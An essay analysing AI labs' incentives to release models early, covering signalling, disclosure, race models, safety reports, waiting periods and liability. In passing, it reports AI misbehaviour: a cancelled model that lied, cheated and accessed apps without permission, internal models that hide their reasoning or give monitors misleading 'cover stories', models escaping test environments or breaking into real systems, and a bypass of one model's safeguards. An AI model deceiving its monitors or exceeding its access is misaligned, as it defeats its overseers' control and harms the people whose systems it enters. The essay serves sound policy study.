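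Serazio is right that sincerity does not settle the matter. But withholding a model and calling it dangerous should persuade people that a lab is strong only if weak labs would find it hard to do the same, and they would find it easy because they have less revenue to give up. Suppose a strong lab would earn 6 by selling its model, a weak lab would earn 1, and a reputation for having a frighteningly powerful model is worth 3. The weak lab then gains 2 by withholding its model, while the strong lab loses 3. If outsiders believed every such claim, most of the claims would come from labs with little to sell.

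Withholding a model is therefore poor evidence of capability unless the lab also gives others something they can check. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by letting dozens of organisations use it. Withholding can be better evidence of care, because a lab that cares about harming people sees less loss in holding back a dangerous model than a lab that doesn't. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) evaluates such signals by how hard they are to send without doing the good deed they imply. A lab with a mediocre model that it never meant to sell can look careful without giving anything up.

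Whether a warning also advertises a model depends partly on the kind of danger. When a lab says that its model is extremely good at hacking, it is also praising the model. OpenAI did not hide that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people expected it to be much better at working without help. But the model's faults were deception and disregard for instructions, which no customer wants in a program with access to company files, so the announcement would have been a poor advertisement.

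Jackson expected some people to say that OpenAI had cancelled the model to excite investors. He answered that many people in AI genuinely fear it, and that talk about safety seemed to be hurting share prices at the time. Some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. So a lab can't count on investors to reward it for raising fears about AI.

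A government may also force a lab to withhold a model, in which case outsiders can't infer anything about the lab's motives from the lack of a release. In 2026, for example, US export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable until the government let Anthropic restore access for some American organisations.

If calling a model dangerous does impress people, that has some benefit for safety, because a lab that gets credit for a model it has withheld has less reason to release it. But after false alarms, outsiders may start to ignore these claims.

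### What a lab keeps inside

None of these substitutes removes the risks of using a powerful model inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July. Researchers also told her that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

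Outsiders learn very little about these risks from the evidence labs use to show capability. Mathematicians can check every line of a proof without learning whether the model that wrote it also tried to escape its test environment. Partners see how the model behaves on their own tasks, but not what it does with the lab's code and computers. According to CSET, Toner has argued that oversight must extend beyond pre-release tests to cover the AI that companies use internally. Such oversight would require labs to disclose much more than a benchmark score.

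Better substitutes could even make the problem worse. Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Investors' demand for visible progress is one pressure to release them. If proofs and partners' results satisfied investors, a lab might keep a model internal for a year instead of two months. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but people outside the lab would face ten more months of risk from a model they could not examine.

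## Disclosure: which facts, made public, weaken the motive

Suppose five labs have unreleased models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test whose results anyone can verify. If no lab publishes its score, investors value every lab at the average of 60, so the lab with 100 gains by publishing. Investors then know that the silent labs average 50, so the lab with 80 publishes too. This continues until only the weakest lab is silent, and investors can infer its score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

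Unravelling can cause premature releases or prevent them, depending on what investors accept as proof of a lab's technical ability. If they accept only a general release, they will assume that a lab holding back its model is weak, which pushes labs to release early. If they also accept test scores, the same suspicion pushes labs to publish scores instead, which harms nobody.

The process stops early if proof is expensive. If publishing a score costs a lab the equivalent of 15 points, the labs with 20 and 40 stay silent. Investors value each at 30, so the lab with 40 would gain only 10 points by publishing.

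### Capability and safety

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions for complete unravelling. Six of them separate capability from safety:

| Condition | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | Roughly, if people trust an overall index | No; misuse, deception and escapes are different problems |
| The firm knows its own quality | Mostly | Only partly |
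| Proof costs nothing | Outside tests are fairly cheap | Good tests take weeks, and some details would help criminals |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Usually | Often not, when the harm falls on strangers |
| Buyers treat silence as bad news | Investors often do | Many customers may not notice |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Released models give a good idea | Nobody knows how safe the best model could be |

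The remaining conditions are that buyers are alike and that competing sellers do not act strategically. Neither holds well for AI, but capability still comes much closer than safety to meeting all the conditions. So labs will probably publish impressive capability scores even if no law requires it, while a lab with poor safety results can often withhold them and lose little.

This imbalance can make safety worse. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality may invest in it and neglect others. A lab that earns investors' approval with public capability scores has a similar reason to move staff from safety tests to work that raises the scores.

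A lab may also keep quiet about safety to protect the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. If a lab announced that its models broke out of their test environments half as often as a rival's, some customers would switch to it, but others might decide not to use AI agents at all.

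### What happens if rivals can see each other's progress

Anything a lab publishes for investors also reaches its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether two profit-seeking labs could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each lab chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to some maximum. Safety research advances more slowly than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced lab is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both labs' profits, and the risk generally grows with that lab's lead over safety research.

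If the risk is low, both labs race. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the labs can hold development to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, because each lab will hold back only if it expects the other to. Restraint then depends on the threat of retaliation. Each lab keeps to the safe speed as long as its rival appears to, and races forever once it sees the rival cheat.

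The threat works less well when cheating takes longer to discover. Fudenberg and Koh added a deployment lag, during which a lab's new capability is invisible to its rival and earns nothing. Suppose safety research advances at half the labs' top speed, and the lag is six months. A lab that secretly races for those six months gains three months of full-speed progress on its rival. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap.

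Their Proposition 4 gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. To illustrate it, suppose a lab's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's lowers them at 40%, and both labs discount future profits at 15%. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Their formulas then give these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
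|---|---|
| 4% | None; the labs race however short the lag |
| 6% | 6 months |
| 8% | 17 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 25% | No limit |

A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both labs to race, whatever the lag. The labs in this model also care only about their own profits, so the model is of little use for studying ordinary misuse, where outsiders bear most of the loss.

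In the model, rivals discover a new capability only when a lab deploys it. If a lab spends three extra months on safety tests before a release, rivals learn of the capability three months later, which makes it harder for them to trust that the lab is not racing. Disclosing internal capabilities would remove this conflict between safety testing and trust. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could make these disclosures.

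### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its level of precautions once, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, everyone suffers the same disaster.

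If two teams know each other's capability, the leader can work out how careful it can be without losing its lead. Suppose each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1 in the model). A leader that is ahead by 0.2 in capability then takes only 20% of the possible precautions, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 takes all of them.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. But the stronger team wins, so a reckless winner requires both teams to be weak. With public information, it is enough for the two to be close, which is often more likely. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum:

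| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information can be safer than private information when the teams are less hostile and precautions matter a lot to the result. It is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but a modern lab already knows its own from testing.

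Both models assume that a disaster would affect everyone, so that assumption can't explain why they disagree. One difference is that Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does, while Fudenberg and Koh's labs can slow down, watch each other and retaliate. Armstrong and colleagues also study the effect of learning how strong a rival is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of learning whether a rival has kept to a safe speed.

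The effect of disclosure also depends on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the one-off choice but let the weaker side win by luck. They found public information riskier than private information only when small leads usually decide the race. In their illustrated case, the ranking changes when a side that drops a tenth of all possible precautions would beat an otherwise equal rival about 65% of the time. When luck matters more than that, knowing the rival's strength makes both sides safer on average, because they often find they are too far apart for dropping precautions to help.

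Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with races between states. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no comparable race. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the theory, and the countries differed in many other ways.

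In today's AI market, customers switch suppliers readily and the lead changes often, so a small lead is seldom decisive, which favours openness. But if labs came to believe that the first lab to automate its own research would stay ahead permanently, even a small lead would seem decisive to them, and news that a rival was two weeks behind could be dangerous.

Even labs that can respond to each other may do worse with a little more openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a lab that stops developing can never restart, and each lab suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is moderate, both might stop at once. But if each lab would learn sooner that the other had stopped, it loses less by waiting for the other to go first, so neither stops. If they would learn sooner still, stopping together becomes possible again. A lab that reports its progress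 every three months might therefore do less for cooperation than one that reports either weekly or never.

### Disclosing internal capabilities

A lab can get credit for a model before its general release if outside evaluators publish its scores early, as happened with Gemini 4 Carbon. Publishing the scores only on release day doesn't weaken the motive to release early, because the lab still has to release the model to get the credit.

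Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a partial example of such disclosure. It covered the models the company had on July 15, including an unreleased one it called only Model 2. Anthropic judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest publicly named model. Investors could learn from this that the company had a better model in reserve, but they could not check the claim, and "slightly more capable" is too vague for them to compare Model 2 with an unreleased model at OpenAI.

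Publishing more precise scores would help investors, but might alarm a lab that learned it was just behind. An outside evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing exactly how capable its best model was. Rivals would then get the information that helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not all of the information that does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Investors would still want to know who was ahead, so labs would have some reason to reveal it.

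On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested a way to measure this (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

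Perplexity suits disclosure because a lab can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, long before a release, and publishing it gives criminals no useful information. But two labs can compare their numbers only if they test on the same text, and a lab that has seen the text in advance can train on it. An outside body would have to choose fresh text and keep it secret until the test.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected the measure to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

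These objections are more serious for a limit on capability than for a signal to investors. A lab near the limit would want its reported perplexity to understate its model's ability, and reinforcement learning offers a way to do that, whereas a lab trying to impress investors would want to overstate it. If both audiences see the same figure, distorting it for one will cause trouble with the other, so the lab has some reason to be honest. But investors who know that perplexity misses important abilities will still want other evidence, and a release is the most familiar kind.

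### Safety results by the release date

Governments have mostly concentrated on safety results.

| Rule | What a large lab must do by release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar report | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
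| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, or an interim version with the full report up to 15 working days later | Voluntary; helps labs show that they comply with EU law, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026 |

California's rule prevents a repeat of what happened in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for weeks without a model card. The rule applies once a lab lets third parties use a model, unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it, so a lab can't always delay its report by releasing the model to selected partners first. The EU's code gives the public less information, because the full report goes to the regulator and the lab publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

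None of the three rules sets a minimum testing period before release. A lab that has tested for a week can report that week's results and launch on schedule. The rules probably delay releases by no more than the time it takes to write the report, unless the results are so bad that the lab would be ashamed to publish them.

That shame could lead a lab to fix the fault, or to look less hard for others. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical finding that firms may collect less information if they must disclose what they learn. For example, a drug company that had to publish all its findings might study side effects less. The theory applies well to AI, because weak tests make a model look safer than it is. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, halving the sensitivity of tests doubles the amount by which they underestimate the danger on average, provided they are equally sensitive at every level of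 danger.

A safety report is most useful if it also describes how hard the lab looked for problems. It should include how long the tests took, which version of the model the testers had, and how much effort they put into drawing out its worst behaviour.

### Testing time and outside testers' access

If a lab had to publish the number of days each tester had with the final model, it could no longer shorten testing without outsiders noticing. Journalists and customers could compare the figure with those for other labs and for the lab's own earlier releases. Unravelling would add some pressure to disclose, because a lab that had given outsiders eight weeks would advertise it, and readers would wonder about a lab that gave no figure. The figure is easy to publish, and testers can confirm it if their contracts let them.

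The number of days between the start of outside testing and release is a crude measure, because automated tests need less time than manual ones and a lab could start the count early by handing over an unfinished version of the model. Investors may also not care about the number, in which case publishing a low one would not hurt the lab. But this disclosure affects the release date more directly than the others, because a lab can improve its figure only by starting outside tests earlier or releasing later.

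A series of reviews by METR shows that access matters as much as time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They had the internal version of Anthropic's report but little else. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

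Independent readers with more information reached the same conclusion, so the published claim was informative. But why the risk is low matters for any later release. A more capable model with the same safeguards may also be safe if the risk is low because the safeguards work, but it could be dangerous if the risk is low because the current model is too weak to do much damage.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One would expect this from a company that chooses which facts to publish, though some of the examples may have been confidential for good reasons. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, such as that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run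 without monitoring or restrictions. An admission like that is more believable than a reassurance, because a company gains nothing by inventing it.

More access changed what METR could conclude. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. Investors would want to know this as much as safety researchers would, because it suggests that the lab's progress may soon accelerate.

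METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish all this. In October, Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, and it removed nothing. In November, it could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the missing facts mattered to the conclusions. With such a statement, readers don't have to guess whether anything important was left out. But if a company vetoes a whole review, the public may never know that the review existed.

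Dranove and Jin explain why that power matters. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Garages that test car emissions can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A tester who needs a lab's goodwill to get access to its next model has a similar incentive, even if the lab doesn't pay the tester.

METR has not been lenient so far. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. Anthropic kept giving METR access despite the criticism. But one company's behaviour in one year can't show what a lab would do if a critical review threatened a release worth billions.

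Outside access can also help a lab discover things it did not know about itself. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts METR had requested, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have kept telling the public, in good faith, that there had been three.

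These reviews came too late to affect many releases. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared more than three months after the date it covered, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between mid-February and mid-March, and came out on May 19. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a two-month delay still leaves a lab two months to race unseen. To influence a release date, evaluators would have to report while the lab was still deciding.

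### Penalties for false capability claims

If labs were fined for exaggerating, outsiders could believe a lab's plain statement about an unreleased model. In the earlier example, being thought strong was worth 10, and a strong lab gave up 2 of that by releasing early to prove itself. Suppose a regulator catches every false claim and fines the lab 12. A weak lab that claimed to be strong would gain 10 and lose 12, so only strong labs make the claim. They get the full 10 without releasing anything. If the regulator catches only half the false claims, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect.

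Besides misleading investors, false claims can make rivals rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and hurried their own programme. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If an AI lab exaggerates what its unreleased model can do, its rivals might similarly cut their testing to match abilities the model does not have.

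But a lab can avoid a fine for a false promise by releasing the product before it is ready. In the earlier example, a lab had promised a model "this summer". It stood to lose 1 by waiting to finish the tests and 3 by skipping them, so it waited. If a regulator fined it 3 for missing the summer, it would lose 4 by waiting, so it would skip the tests and release an unready model, causing another 6 in harm to outsiders.

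A regulator can largely avoid this by leaving honest forecasts alone, as the law generally does now, and punishing only false statements about what a model has already done. A lab can't make a false test score true by releasing the model. Claims that fall between forecasts and statements about past results are harder to handle. If a lab says it "has" a model that can run a company's accounts, it may mean a finished system or a prototype that managed it once. Fear of a fine might lead the lab to release the prototype as proof. The regulator could reduce that risk by accepting a confidential demonstration to an independent tester as a defence.

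California's SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule is mainly useful against false reassurance, but it might also cover a lab that falsely called its model too dangerous to release. The penalty for a large lab is at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter to a company about to raise billions of dollars. Under securities law, investors who lost money can sue a listed company for much more. Neither law protects against an exaggeration that nobody can check, so penalties will work best for claims that an outside tester has the access to verify.

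## Commitments and rules on when to release

A lab that has already proved its strength may still hurry, because a rival could release first and take its customers. Both labs would gain if they could agree to wait. In Qi's model of two labs, when the first to release gets 70% of the market, racing is worth 0.21 to each. If both wait until time 2.40, when their AI systems are much better, each gets 0.36. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit both.

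### What makes a promise to wait credible

A lab that releases just before 2.40, while its rival is still keeping its promise, gets 70% of the market with a good model, which is worth 0.50. It gains 0.14 by cheating, so the agreement holds only if the penalty for cheating is larger. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or retaliation, but someone has to notice the breach before they can impose it. Qi adds that labs will find it easier to cooperate when being first matters less. If the first lab gets only 55% of the market, it gains 0.04 by cheating.

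A promise is harder to keep if it doesn't bind the rival. If only one lab promises to wait until 2.40, it can expect just 0.21 from keeping its word, because the other lab will release first. It would get 0.50 by breaking its word at the last moment, so the penalty for doing so has to exceed 0.29, twice as much as before.

A one-sided promise would do a lot of good, though, if everyone believed it. The other lab would no longer fear losing the race, so it would also wait until almost 2.40. The lab that made the promise would lose nothing, since racing was worth only 0.21 to it. Qi does not draw this conclusion, and it holds only for two labs, because with a third, the two that had promised nothing would race each other.

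A public promise can also protect a lab's reputation while it delays a release. If the lab has said in advance that it will wait for certain tests, outsiders have less reason to take the delay as a sign of weakness. Weak labs could make the same promise to hide their weakness, but as in the earlier signalling example, strong labs can still do better when every lab waits than when weak labs copy their early releases.

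### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Qi reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing.

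That argument applies better to the race as a whole than to any particular model. Anthropic protects few people by waiting if a rival already sells a model that is just as good at hacking, because criminals can use that one. If no rival has such a model, waiting protects people for as long as the lead lasts. Two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and its partners used the time to repair security holes.

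OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To use this exception, OpenAI had to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The exception makes some sense, because a safeguard achieves less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful competitor. If every lab adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry. Still, a promise with a stated exception may last longer than an absolute one, which a company under pressure is more likely to abandon altogether.

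In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve future ones. Amodei listed pausing model launches among the company's voluntary measures as well (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

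| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | What would breaking it cost? | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment, until February 2026 | Only partly, since Anthropic judged its own safety measures | Embarrassment, which it could reduce by changing the policy first | No |
| OpenAI's safeguards, April 2025 | Partly; it had to announce any adjustment | Embarrassment | No, and a rival's release could loosen them |
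| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Evaluators working inside the company could | Embarrassment | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Evaluators working inside the company could | Very little, since Anthropic calls it an experiment | No |

Evaluators inside the company are the main improvement on earlier promises. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. By November, some evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

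The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The group also estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

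Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer extremely small. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway progress from extremely capable AI, for a total wait of 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For that reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the two estimates don't confirm each other.

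Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different effects of a delay. Anthropic could lose its place as the leading seller of AI models by waiting six weeks, even if the wait hardly affected when the industry develops dangerous ones.

Of the three measures, only the pause on launches directly changes release dates. The other two may not delay any release. Anthropic may sell a model during the 14 days when it can't use the model for research. It could also recover the six weeks lost in pretraining by shortening the tests at the end, but that would improve one safeguard while weakening another.

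Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. This is weak evidence that investors approved, since other news can move the price of a newly listed share, and Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its filing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that restraint can spread through competition for staff. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, recruitment can reward careful labs as well as fast ones. But this is his own account, and a rival gives up much less by copying a test or a published policy than by copying a delay. In September, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look safer while trying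 not to slow down so much that customers left.

### A minimum standard or a fixed wait

If companies can't make each other wait to release, a government could. In Qi's main example, the best release date for society is 2.64, when a model's quality reaches 0.93. A regulator that banned any release below 0.93 would get both labs to release on that date, since neither could release earlier or gain by waiting longer. Society's net benefit would be 0.71 by Qi's measure.

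A lower standard has to be above about 0.52 to be better than none, although Qi claims that it only has to require more than the racing labs already achieve. With no rule, one lab releases at time 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40, which gives society a payoff of 0.06. Under a standard of 0.5, which a lab reaches at time 0.69, the second lab gets 0.23 by releasing at once and 0.21 by waiting. So both labs release mediocre models, and society gets nothing because the models' harms exactly cancel their benefits.

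Real regulators would also struggle to measure what they want to require. The EU has repeatedly missed its deadlines for technical standards under its AI Act, as Qi notes. Even a precise measure, such as the perplexity limit OpenAI has suggested, can be easy to get around. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly.

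A fixed waiting period seems simpler because a regulator only has to count days, but Qi argues that it backfires if a lab must stop improving its model once it announces that the model is ready. The labs would then compete to announce first. In Qi's example, where the first lab gets 60% of the market and the wait is 0.3, the labs announce at 0.42 instead of releasing at 0.72. The public still gets the model at 0.72, but its quality falls from about 0.51 to 0.34.

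However, this result does not follow from Qi's equations. The wait postpones income by the same amount whether a lab goes first or second, so it doesn't change when going first becomes worthwhile. The labs would still announce at 0.72, and would release a model of the same quality at 1.02. They would announce at 0.42 only if they could keep improving the model during the wait, and then its quality would not fall.

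| Rule | Announcement | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | None needed | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Frozen model, Qi's stated result | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Frozen model, by Qi's equations | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Model can still improve, by Qi's equations | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

A waiting period therefore does not backfire in this model, but it doesn't improve the product either. If the regulator bars changes during the wait, the public gets the same product later. If the regulator allows changes, labs announce unfinished products early and release them when they would have anyway. To get a better product, the regulator has to start the waiting period at an event that labs can't bring forward as easily, such as the end of training, and let them keep improving the product afterwards. If the waiting period still started at 0.72, labs would release at 1.02 with a quality of 0.64.

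Qi compares freezing a model to American drug approval, where a company can't change a drug's formula during the review. He also suggests that China freezes models. Since August 2023, companies there have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. He doesn't measure how this has affected quality.

The American interventions of 2026 still allowed some changes. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, it built a better system for detecting attempts to get around its safeguards. A lab can often improve such a system without retraining the model, so a regulator could let the lab make the release safer while keeping the model fixed so that testers know what they are testing.

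A frozen wait may also help in ways that Qi's model leaves out, since testers might find a dangerous ability or defenders might repair their software. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued in August that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period, Axios reported. Her approach would avoid pointless waiting, but someone other than the lab has to decide when the lab has met the standard.

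### Making labs pay for harm

Governments could instead charge a lab for the harm its release causes and let the lab choose the date. In Qi's main example, such a charge moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78. The charge closes about 54% of the gap between racing and the best outcome, whether the second lab releases early, as Qi assumes, or waits. It can't close the whole gap because the first lab still wins most of the market. Qi recommends combining it with a minimum standard.

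Liability makes a lab pay for harm after it happens, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the best release date in advance. But victims have to discover that a model was involved and prove that the lab was responsible, which is difficult when a criminal has used the model to break into a victim's computer. If only a quarter of victims succeed, and courts award only their actual losses, the lab pays for a quarter of the harm. Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the lab and its insurers can pay.

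As in the earlier signalling example, weak labs would stop copying early releases if they had to pay for all the harm those releases caused. Strong labs might also stop releasing early if misuse of their more capable models cost them enough.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a rule for all labs could achieve compared with one lab's restraint. In the model, each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each lab takes into account only a third of the risk it adds.

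The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

That rule is drastic, because it cuts capability research from 50% of each lab's computing power to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the risk of catastrophe would still be 47%.

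If only one lab adopts the drastic limit, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. This supports a weaker version of Kaplan's argument, that restraint by one lab helps, but not very much. In Qi's two-lab model, a believable promise by one lab ended the race because the other had no rival left to fear. In Gan's model, the other two labs still have each other to fear.

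Gan's figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose a strength of competition at which racing labs would spend 50% on research, so the model can't be evidence that real labs race that fast. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the common rule would reduce risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

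The model also concerns the speed of development rather than release dates, and it ignores what labs earn from customers during development. A lab that obeyed the common rule could release what it had already built as early as it liked, and might have more reason to, because the rule would free computing power for customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a practical version in which auditors verify how each lab uses its computing power. In one of their examples, the share spent on capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a cap of 15% would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Such a cap could have this effect without delaying the next product.

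### Governments and release dates in 2026

The US government has already changed the dates of several releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using it or the less restricted Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards that let it search for security holes. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

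Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. But Amazon found it within three days of the release, so a little more outside testing might have caught it beforehand. The suspension cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of Fable's sales. A lab that expects a similar suspension has a stronger reason to finish its tests before release.

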